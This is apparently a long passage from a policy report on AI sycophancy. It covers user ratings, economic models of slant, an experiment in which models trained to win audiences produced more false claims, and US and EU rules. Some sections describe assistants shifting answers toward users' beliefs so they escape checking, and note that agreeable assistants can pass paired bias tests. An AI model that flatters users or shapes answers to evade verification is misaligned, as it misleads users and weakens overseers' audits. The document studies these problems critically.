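The participants didn't want more agreement than the ordinary chatbot gave them. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the evidence for that difference is weak. They preferred GPT-5.2, the newer of the two underlying models, to GPT-4o by 5.6 percentage points, so the quality of the model mattered more to them than extra agreement.

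The studies suggest that approval rises steeply when an answer moves from opposing the user to giving both sides, and much less after that. In PARETO, the first step raised approval by 0.21 and the second by 0.06. In the decision experiment, going beyond ordinary levels of agreement gained nothing. This pattern is encouraging for a mirror design, but it comes from combining very different experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that agreement may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity, and the large loss of approval among conservatives on abortion suggests that balance may also lose more approval on those subjects.

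### One rating and months of use

All these ratings come from brief encounters. PARETO participants read four short answers, and the decision experiment took about an hour. PARETO participants who approved of an answer also tended to say they would use the AI in future, which the researchers take as a sign that a neutral assistant could succeed commercially. But it is easy to say so in a survey, and the participants never had to choose between two assistants over several weeks.

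Small differences could add up. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1% of users leave an agreeable assistant each week and 1.5% leave a balanced one. After six months, the agreeable assistant would have kept 77% of its users and the balanced one 68%. A gap of half a percentage point in one week would be very hard to detect in a survey, but a company would care about losing an extra 9% of its users.

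Users may also come to value balanced answers more over time. A user who repeats a one-sided argument to a colleague and hears an obvious objection may trust the assistant less afterwards. A user who got the objection from the assistant first may value the assistant more, even if they rated its answer lower. A single rating can't capture either reaction, because the user gives it before talking to the colleague.

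A better test, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign people to a balanced or an agreeable assistant for several months. It would record how often they returned and how well they could describe the views of people who disagreed with them.

### Equal approval is still a form of popularity

Maximum equal approval is a way of optimising for popularity, with the added rule that neither side may be much happier than the other. Its formula includes people's approval but not the sources or the facts, so it isn't a compromise between neutrality and popularity.

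In the invented carbon tax scores, the chosen answer left out that 85% of economists favour the tax, because mentioning it pleased supporters but annoyed opponents. A mirror design whose target included economists would have to mention it.

Stray describes maximum equal approval as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view. It fits the aim of describing a dispute in terms that each side accepts, but not Wikipedia's principle of due weight, which disregards public opinion. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by how many people hold each position. If an answer has room for four sides, their method represents any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population. It could leave out a position with strong evidence but few supporters.

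Once a side is included, its size stops mattering, so opponents who made up 10% of the population would influence the answer as much as the other 90%. The researchers defend this as a protection for minorities, which often have less power. Equalising the scores also gives each side an incentive to be hard to please. If one side rated every answer lower because it distrusted AI, the answer would move in its favour. PARETO shows little sign of this, as the balanced answers scored almost the same with both sides, but participants had no reason to think that their ratings would change anything.

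Factual disputes are a bigger problem. PARETO avoided purely factual ones, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't the same as truth. They expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push the chosen answer towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research. It would only work if somebody noticed the error. If supporters and opponents of a carbon tax both overestimated its effect on petrol prices, both sides could approve of an answer that repeated the mistake, and correcting it might lower their approval.

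A developer could avoid some of these problems by deciding what an answer must contain before anyone rates it. The developer would take the facts and the proportions from the sources, and use equal approval only to choose between ways of presenting them. With the invented scores, requiring the economists' views would leave only one of the five answers. Opponents would give it 0.62 instead of 0.68, and supporters would give it 0.72 instead of 0.69.

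## How competition and revenue affect the choice

A developer that accepts slightly lower approval from users to keep its answers balanced may lose some of them to a rival that doesn't. How strongly competition pushes assistants towards agreeing with users depends on why people like agreement. Economists studied this question for newspapers two decades ago, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

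### Readers who enjoy agreement

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant a story by choosing which facts to print. In their example, two newspapers report a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3% without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a gloomy economist and leaves out the earlier figure. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", quotes a cheerful stock market strategist and leaves out the current level.

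Readers in this model also dislike heavy slanting, so the paper that pleases them most compromises between their belief and the evidence:

report = *w* × belief + (1 − *w*) × evidence

The weight *w* is larger if readers care more about confirmation and less about slant. Suppose *w* is 0.5 and opinions about a carbon tax run from −1 (a terrible idea) to +1 (an excellent one). If the evidence is neutral, at 0, and every reader is at +1, the newspaper reports +0.5. A second newspaper would also print +0.5, because a more accurate report would please readers less, so the two newspapers compete by cutting their prices.

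When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. If beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, a monopoly newspaper reports a neutral 0 to keep everyone. Two rival newspapers slant towards −1.5 and +1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's belief. They end up reporting −0.75 and +0.75. They move that far apart to avoid a price war, since readers are less likely to switch to a cheaper newspaper if it is very different from the one they read.

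Many people use assistants for free, so there is less of a price war to avoid. With fixed prices, the two newspapers in this example would gain readers by moving towards the middle. But an assistant, unlike a newspaper, can write a different edition for every reader. Each user then resembles a market where everyone agrees. Supporters of the tax get +0.5, opponents get −0.5, and a new competitor changes only the price.

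Personalisation also removes the model's most hopeful result, that someone who reads two newspapers with opposite slants can recover all the facts because each prints what the other leaves out. Two assistants that both slant towards the user would leave out many of the same facts, so asking the second for another opinion might add very little.

On most policy issues, though, the PARETO ratings suggest the reward for slanting is small, so modest damage to a company's reputation could outweigh it.

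### Readers who judge quality by agreement

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that slant can arise even if readers want only the truth. Readers often can't observe how good a source is, so they judge it partly by whether its reports are plausible. Someone who thinks cold fusion is very unlikely will reasonably suspect a newspaper of poor judgement if it reports that scientists have achieved it.

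Suppose that a reader is 80% sure of A and that a source is equally likely to be always right or to guess by tossing a coin. An always-right source reports A with a probability of 80%, as far as the reader knows, and a guessing source with a probability of 50%. The reader's trust, meaning the probability that the source is always right, starts at 50% and changes as follows:

after a report of A: 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 62%

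after a report of B: 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The reader has made no mistake here, but the source has learned that reporting B is bad for its reputation.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model, the weaker source has real evidence instead of a coin flip. Suppose its evidence is right 90% of the time. If it reported honestly, it would report A 74% of the time, while the always-right source would report A 80% of the time. To avoid looking inferior, the weaker source has to report A 80% of the time too, which means reporting A in about 23% of the cases where its evidence favours B. Readers then get worse information, and the source itself could earn more if something forced all sources to be honest.

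Later fact-checking reduces this slant, because being caught in an error damages readers' trust more than surprising them does. With the numbers above, a source that shares its readers' initial beliefs, and whose income rises in proportion to their trust, would report honestly if readers later learned the truth in only about 30% of cases.

Independent outlets can check each other by exposing errors. Outlets with the same owner and a shared reputation have no incentive to do this, so adding more of them doesn't help. Competition can also fail when outlets divide the audience by belief. Left-wing and right-wing readers then see only the outlet that shares their views, and both outlets can keep slanting their reports unless the truth comes out often enough by other means.

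The evidence in the paper fits this account fairly well. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. *New York Times* sports editors showed no overall favouritism towards the New York football teams, although many of their readers would presumably have enjoyed it. In both cases, the result is known soon after the prediction. Gentzkow and Shapiro expect more slant where the truth emerges late or never, as in coverage of tax policy and global warming, both of which bear on a carbon tax.

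Because computer code fails visibly when it is wrong, an assistant could be careful about code and still slant its account of a carbon tax. Competition between assistants would help most if users compared the assistants' answers and at least one developer had a reason to contradict the user.

It is hard to tell whether readers enjoy agreement or mistake it for quality. People rate studies as better done when the findings support their views, which fits both explanations. The difference matters to a developer because better fact-checking would do much more for people who want the truth than for people who want to be agreed with.

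### Checking surprising answers

Fact-checking can encourage sycophancy if users check some answers more than others. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026), a theoretical paper dated December 1, considers a company that advertises its model's excellent results in, say, advanced mathematics. A user with a question about tax can't tell whether the model is equally reliable on that subject. The company wants her to believe it is, but earns nothing directly when the model agrees with her.

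Suppose the user expects a carbon tax to cut emissions by 10%, and the model's evidence points to 20%. The best estimate lies between the two, and the more reliable the evidence, the closer it is to 20%. In the paper's main numerical example, a model as good as advertised gives its evidence a weight of 0.97, which would make the answer 19.7%. The real model is weaker on this topic and should give its evidence a weight of only 0.3, which would make the answer 13%.

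In Gentzkow and Shapiro's setting, a source can only report A or B, and agreement with the reader suggests quality. When the answer is an estimate, one far from what the user expects suggests a reliable model, so a weak model can look strong only by moving away from the user's expectation.

If the user never checks the model's answers, the company does best by multiplying the gap between her expectation and the model's honest answer by 1.8, which turns an honest 13% into 15.4%. If she checks a random quarter of all answers, the company's best answer falls to 13.6%. Checking every answer lowers it to 13.2%, which is still an exaggeration.

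Most people probably accept an answer that sounds right and check one that surprises them. A check tends to hurt the weaker model even when it has answered honestly, because its estimates are usually further from the truth than the advertised model's. The company therefore benefits from answers close to what the user already believes, because they don't attract checks.

If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by making some answers sycophantic. In the paper's example, users never check a fully expected answer, but the chance that they check rises with surprise, to nearly a quarter for a very surprising answer. The company's best policy is then to shift about 85% of the model's estimates towards the user's belief and exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

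Advertising greater reliability makes this worse, because each check is then more disappointing. Sycophancy fades when the model is almost as reliable as advertised, and also when it has almost no information about the topic, because the company would then have to exaggerate nearly everything to make the model look competent.

Cheng and Reshidi offer no evidence that any company behaves this way. They assume that users know the company's policy and draw perfect inferences from it, which is a demanding assumption for ordinary users. The answers in their model are also single numbers, whereas an assistant usually slants a political answer by leaving things out. Still, a company could arrive at such a policy without planning it. If users abandoned a version of an assistant after checking its answers and finding errors, a company that chose its releases by how often users came back could end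 up with a version whose answers users are less likely to check.

Removing the reward for agreement may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. If it isn't, a developer would do better to check unsurprising answers as carefully as surprising ones. The model still wouldn't be perfectly honest, but an error as small as answering 13.2% instead of 13% is acceptable.

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) describes how competition could favour honest answers. In their model, a judge chooses between an informed source and one that is only guessing. She has a rough idea of the truth, so she can rule out some answers but not others. If both answers seem possible and she picks at random, the guesser does best by giving moderate answers close to what she would expect. If she instead favours the more extreme answer, that advantage disappears and the informed source does best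 by telling the truth.

The judge's own knowledge still matters a great deal. If her information is off by at most 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, she would choose the informed source about 91% of the time, compared with 67% if it could be off by as much as 1.

Hörner and Onuchic apply this to the people who compare answers during post-training. The preference for agreeable answers in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena suggests that real raters lean the other way. A developer could ask them to choose the less expected of two answers when both seem equally credible. Raters who applied that rule too eagerly would reward exaggeration, so the developer would need to test it first.

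### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

These theories leave open what happens when someone trains a language model to beat competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different biographies, who read two competing messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. The simpler training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages. The second method also taught them to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then looked for false or harmful content. The table shows the results for the second method. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time.

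| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

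The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look worse than these numbers do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose only 5.7%. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from a version of Qwen that gained only 2.4%. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain with 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same trained model. The gains are percentage points above an even 50% win rate, while the harms are relative increases from mostly low starting points.

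Falsehoods also explain little of the models' success in sales. Llama's false pitches became 0.3 percentage points more common, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of those 5.9 points. GPT-4o may have missed subtler deception, but a seller could probably have filtered out the false claims and kept most of the improvement. On social media, Qwen's extra falsehoods could account for at most 3.1 points of its 7.5-point gain.

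The simulated audiences were somewhat realistic. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But neither the participants nor the simulated shoppers received the product, so they couldn't discover false claims, such as that a watch case was silicone. Gentzkow and Shapiro would expect the most slant under these conditions. A real seller would have more reason to be careful, because of refunds, bad reviews and lawsuits.

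Writing a sales pitch is also very different from answering a question about a carbon tax. The experiment suggests that competing for an audience can make a model less truthful as a side effect, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with an assistant whose users want information.

### Subscriptions, advertising and business customers

A company that develops an assistant also has to decide whose approval brings in revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and usage-based fees from developers who use its models.

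With a flat monthly fee, a long conversation brings in no more money than a short one and costs more to run. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for retaining customers rather than prolonging their conversations. Someone who asks two questions a month and trusts the answers is very valuable to the company, but so is someone who stays because the assistant always takes their side.

Advertising income usually grows with use, so companies that sell advertising gain directly from engagement. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several messages and to run the auctions for sponsored placements. The subject of the conversation also matters, because many advertisers would certainly pay to appear beside a question about which heat pump to buy, but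 probably not beside one about whether a country should tax carbon. Companies may therefore be more tempted to steer people towards shopping than to flatter their politics, though nothing in these reports shows that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October they were running in 83 countries, and the number of advertisers had grown from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. In early December, the company's finance chief said annualised ad revenue had reached $3 billion after a surge on Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualised figures project recent income over a whole year, so a rate measured just after Cyber Monday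 may not last.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's annualized revenue was nearly $50 billion in September (KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*) and still about $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Advertising was therefore equivalent to about 4% of that before the holidays and 6% after Cyber Monday.

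Spread over more than a billion weekly users, $3 billion in ad revenue comes to less than $3 per user a year. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, at least 80 times as much. OpenAI therefore loses far more when one subscriber cancels than when one free user chats a little less.

But that could change, because OpenAI needs new sources of growth. Its November revenue was 20% less than it had hoped, according to Landymore's account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. When *Fortune* asked about the slowdown, the company pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

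Business customers often have better reasons to want accuracy. An accounting firm that has to pay for wrong tax advice will probably test an assistant before buying it, and its staff will notice many of the errors. Other businesses want a model that appeals to their own customers. A company that buys a model to write sales pitches is in much the same position as the sellers in El and Zou's experiment, and a shop that installs a chatbot wants it to keep customers happy. Charging by use can also reward longer answers, even if they are no more helpful.

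Anthropic dominates the business market, according to Landymore. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising on products other than their AI assistants, and Microsoft sells a lot of software to businesses. But a company's main source of income doesn't determine how it trains its assistant.

### When accuracy pays

Reputation can favour accuracy as well as agreement, depending on whether users find out about errors. Professionals often find out quickly. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist may hear about it from a judge, and an engineer's faulty calculation may fail in testing. Professionals also know enough to spot some errors themselves, as the researchers who voted in SciArena seemed to do with citations.

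If a company sells the same model to professionals and the public, everyone benefits from the professionals' demands. It could instead sell a blunt version to law firms and a warm, agreeable one to everybody else, which is easy once an assistant has selectable personalities.

Companies that compete on their models' ability may have less reason to compete through flattery. Landymore attributes OpenAI's flat sales largely to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, which suggests that customers care how good a model is. However, a model can win customers with its ability at coding or mathematics and still summarise a political debate unfairly.

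Public backlash can work quickly, as it did when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. But that update's flattery was so absurd that users enjoyed sharing it. An opponent of the carbon tax is less likely to share a polite, accurately cited answer that leaves out the refunds, because nothing about it is funny.

An independent auditor could make such omissions visible by publishing each assistant's answers to supporters and opponents side by side. If the auditor repeated this after each major update, a company that slanted its answers would risk its reputation even if no users complained.

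## What developers promise and what governments require

An auditor who shows that an assistant slants its answers can embarrass the company, but can accuse it of breaking a rule only if a rule exists. Developers write some of these rules in public documents about how their models should behave. Governments write others, mainly as conditions in their purchasing contracts and as duties for very large online services.

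### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI first published its rules, called the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised them several times. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes a section called "Seek the truth together", under which the assistant should avoid steering users with an agenda, be objective by default, give critical feedback when appropriate, and be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. An update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

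The Spec also ranks its rules, which determines what should happen when an objective answer would displease the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard rules, which are mostly about safety and which nobody can override, rank above defaults. Truthfulness and objectivity are "user-level" defaults, which only an explicit instruction can change. Tone and style are "guideline-level" defaults, which the model can adjust in response to hints.

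An opponent of the carbon tax who complains about heating bills should therefore get a more sympathetic tone but the same substance. If the same person asks for the strongest case against the tax, the assistant should write it. OpenAI insists on an explicit request so that the user can see why the answer changed.

That reason is good when the instruction comes from the user, but businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can also give instructions. A campaign group could tell a chatbot to argue only against the tax, and its users might never see that instruction. OpenAI's separate usage policies might rule out some products of this kind, but the ranking of defaults doesn't.

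Objectivity also does not guarantee a full mirror design. It limits who can change an answer, but two answers that both seem objective could still give quite different amounts of space to the 60 supporting sources and the 40 opposing ones.

In the Spec, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, also called system prompts, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

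The second commitment is the closest OpenAI comes to renouncing optimisation for popularity, but it doesn't rule out training on user approval, since a thumbs-up is some evidence that an answer helped. Someone also has to decide what counts as "non-beneficial". If a user spends two hours discussing a quarrel with ChatGPT and rates the conversation highly, OpenAI could sincerely count that time as beneficial, even if the user ends up less willing to apologise.

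The three commitments differ a lot in how easily an outsider could detect a breach.

| Commitment | Possible breach | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Only explicit instructions override objectivity | Users who merely reveal their politics get different arguments | Yes, by asking the same question under several identities |
| No system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity | A hidden instruction to favour one side | Only if someone leaks or extracts the message, and intent would still be hard to prove |
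| Answers optimised for user benefit | Training on revenue or on harmful extra use | Hardly, without internal records |

Timoneda's conversations with GPT-5.5 about abortion already provide evidence about the first commitment. Users told the model their views but didn't ask it to adopt them, and its answers still moved towards those views. This is hard to reconcile with a default that only explicit instructions can change. The script did press the model for a direct answer, but in the same way for every user.

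OpenAI can reply that the Spec is a target, not a description of what its models do now. The company usually writes it zero to three months ahead of current behaviour and acknowledges that its production models don't fully comply. This makes the promise hard to break outright, because OpenAI can treat any failure as unfinished work. But critics can at least hold the company to its commitment to treat any training that teaches a model to behave inconsistently with the Spec as a serious bug.

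The third commitment is much harder to check. Outsiders learned only through a *New York Times* investigation that OpenAI had favoured a version of GPT-4o that users were more likely to return to. The Spec also covers only the model, not product features such as custom instructions and memory.

### Rules and behaviour at other developers

Anthropic publishes its rules for Claude as a constitution, but published rules reveal only part of how a developer controls political answers. Timoneda points out that human raters apply the written rules together with their own judgement, and that a developer can later add system messages, classifiers that block requests and filters that alter answers. An outsider usually can't tell which of these produced a particular answer. For example, Claude's greater willingness to take a position with strong conservatives could come from a deliberate rule, an accident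 of training or something added afterwards.

Grok, xAI's assistant, shows how much a system prompt can matter. In May 2025, it repeatedly brought up an alleged "genocide of white people" in South Africa, a claim that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had also made publicly. *Chatbots as a Source of Information?*, published by Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA, reports that some observers saw political bias in the model, while xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

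If xAI's explanation is right, the company could have made a commitment like OpenAI's and still said it never intended to compromise objectivity, because somebody had changed the instructions without permission. A stronger promise would cover who can edit the system prompt and how quickly the company must disclose a change.

Urman and Makhortykh, outside researchers whose 2025 study Timoneda cites, found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but only 19% in English. A policy of caution can therefore leave one group of users with far less information than another. The study doesn't establish whether Google intended the difference or whether newer versions still behave this way.

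Meta tuned a variant of Llama 4 for human preference and entered it on LMArena. This is evidence that Meta sought popularity in a contest, but it doesn't establish how Meta ranks popularity against neutrality in the assistant it gives the public.

### What the companies' bias tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five variants with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic tests Claude for even-handedness with pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions. Neither test includes follow-up messages.

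These are sensible tests of whether a model helps one side more than the other. If Claude wrote an excellent essay for a carbon tax and a grudging one against it, a paired test should show the difference.

But an assistant optimised for popularity could pass the same paired test. Suppose it writes equally persuasive essays for both sides when asked, and also agrees with whichever side a user seems to be on. A supporter and an opponent would then get different accounts of the debate in ordinary conversations. The test wouldn't detect this, because none of its prompts reveal an opinion and then ask for information.

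OpenAI's five variants are better suited to finding this fault, because a slanted question resembles what a partisan user might type. If the graders penalise answers that adopt the slant, the test can detect an assistant that follows the user's wording, but not one that follows a saved profile or gives in to the user in the third message.

Neither test measures proportions. Depending on what the graders considered biased, an assistant could do well on both tests either by giving the two sides of the carbon tax debate equal space or by reporting the 60 to 40 split. The instructions to the graders therefore matter at least as much as the number of prompts.

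OpenAI has also released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, which uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's requirements as possible. OpenAI reports that its models have become more compliant over time, and attributes a small part of the trend to judging older models by newer rules. Publishing the scenarios lets outsiders criticise them, but also makes good results weaker evidence of how the models behave in the wide range of unusual real conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges training can never fully cover.

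### The US order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy, but a developer that sells the same model to the public may change it for everyone.

The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) quotes the passage where the order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of a dogma. That example is awkward in a rule about neutrality, because DEI is associated with one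 side.

Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. This exception could allow sycophancy. Suppose a government employee mentions opposing a carbon tax, and the assistant takes their side. The developer could argue that it never encoded a view on the tax and that the employee prompted the answer. The answer might still breach the requirement to be objective, but probably not the ban on encoded judgements.

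In December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. His memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), required them to put the principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to those systems too. It also doesn't require the principles for models acquired under free, open-source licences.

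At a minimum, agencies must ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. For more sensitive uses, they can also ask about system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and features that make a model cite its sources. The memo advises against demanding a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

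The law firm Crowell & Moring stresses in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model and only makes vendors explain how they build, train and modify theirs. That slightly understates its force, because under the guidance agencies should also make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

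Agencies still depend heavily on what vendors tell them. Hickok (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. One test the memo suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics, but an assistant can pass this kind of test while agreeing with everybody.

The memo also requires agencies to let employees report answers that violate the principles. These reports can help find errors, but people are more likely to report an answer that annoys them than one that flatters them. If opponents of a carbon tax complained whenever an assistant mentioned the economists, and nobody complained about omissions they liked, the reports would measure approval rather than neutrality.

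### From principles to contracts

Agencies have had to turn these principles into terms that contractors can follow. The Department of Energy's contract clause went further than the order. It appears in the department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter with the same title as Vought's memo.

Under that clause, an AI system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The clause mostly concerns results, so the government can test for violations more easily than it can prove the intentions that the order prohibits. The only exception is when a user explicitly requests a perspective. Mentioning an opinion isn't enough, so an assistant that tailored its answers to employees' politics would have a much weaker defence.

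Contractors must test for systematic bias and fix any material bias the government identifies, at no extra cost. If they don't, the Department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract. However, the clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions, even though that could easily decide the result.

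"Any viewpoint" is also too broad. It includes the view that the climate isn't changing, which any accurate answer disfavours. The truth-seeking half of the same clause requires factual answers, but the clause doesn't specify which half prevails. A sensible official would presumably put the facts first, but a cautious contractor might prefer an answer that offends nobody.

Even on questions of value, the clause doesn't specify what mix of views an answer should reflect. The contractor has to guess whether an official would want an answer about the carbon tax to follow published sources, follow the views of economists or give each side equal space, and the next official might disagree.

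The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has instead loosened its proposed AI requirements. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to its draft clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The version the GSA issued in the autumn drops most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

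Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to respond to factual questions and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This comes closer to regulating what developers optimise for than the Energy Department's test of results does. Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. An update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could trigger that duty, provided the contractor had measured the problem.

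The GSA kept some vague language, though. It can test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. The clause sets looser neutrality requirements for contractors but gives the government more freedom to stop using their models.

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't object to testing for bias. But McSherry worries that officials could label certain content "ideological" and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees a similar risk in the demand for objectivity, but considers the final clause less open to political abuse than the earlier drafts.

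Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and took it as a sign that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. She is probably right about broad neutrality clauses. A narrower clause could work better, because a tester could check whether a model complied. It could require the model to give users with opposing views the same account of a dispute, and it could name the sources whose balance that account should reflect.

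The Pentagon has kept the original wording. On October 20, 2026, it sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the principles and told them compliance was mandatory. But the templates are adaptable, so different parts of the department can demand different evidence from the same vendor.

As of December 2026, the policy still exists in several versions. The GSA clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. It will remain policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, for which it has set no dates. Vought's memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

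### ChatGPT as a search engine in the EU

The European Union instead treats ChatGPT as a source of risks to the public rather than as a product that a government might buy. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

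EU law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT can do this. Classifying it as an online platform would have given OpenAI a shield against liability, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

But ChatGPT often answers without searching, and it is unclear how far the new duties apply to those answers. Stan describes the designation as covering the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain. They note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two, and that OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.

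The difference could affect the carbon tax question. If ChatGPT searches the web and cites ten articles, the law clearly covers its choice of sources. If it answers from its training, OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't apply, although the user may not notice any difference.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, so nobody can yet judge how well the rules work. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the company will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those to elections, fundamental rights, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine add media pluralism to the list and argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

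None of this requires a balanced answer. A risk assessment could show that ChatGPT neglects local newspapers without settling how often it should cite them. The duty to protect mental well-being might restrain an assistant that encouraged unhealthy use, but it doesn't forbid OpenAI from training on user approval or choosing models by how often users return.

The disclosure duties are more promising. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks and OpenAI's attempts to reduce them. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking visitors away from news sites. Researchers without approval, including those at nonprofits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

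Researchers could, for example, ask OpenAI for A/B test results to see whether versions that users returned to more often were also more sycophantic. They would have to show that the request concerned a systemic risk, and OpenAI might resist. But the results could help outsiders check the promise not to optimise for non-beneficial time on site, which they otherwise can't do. OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of the ads it shows and include its advertising system in the risk assessment.

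The American and European rules regulate quite different things.

| Rule | Content of answers | Optimisation target | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order and OMB memo | Truthful and nonpartisan | No intentional encoding of partisan judgements | Documents for the agency buying the model |
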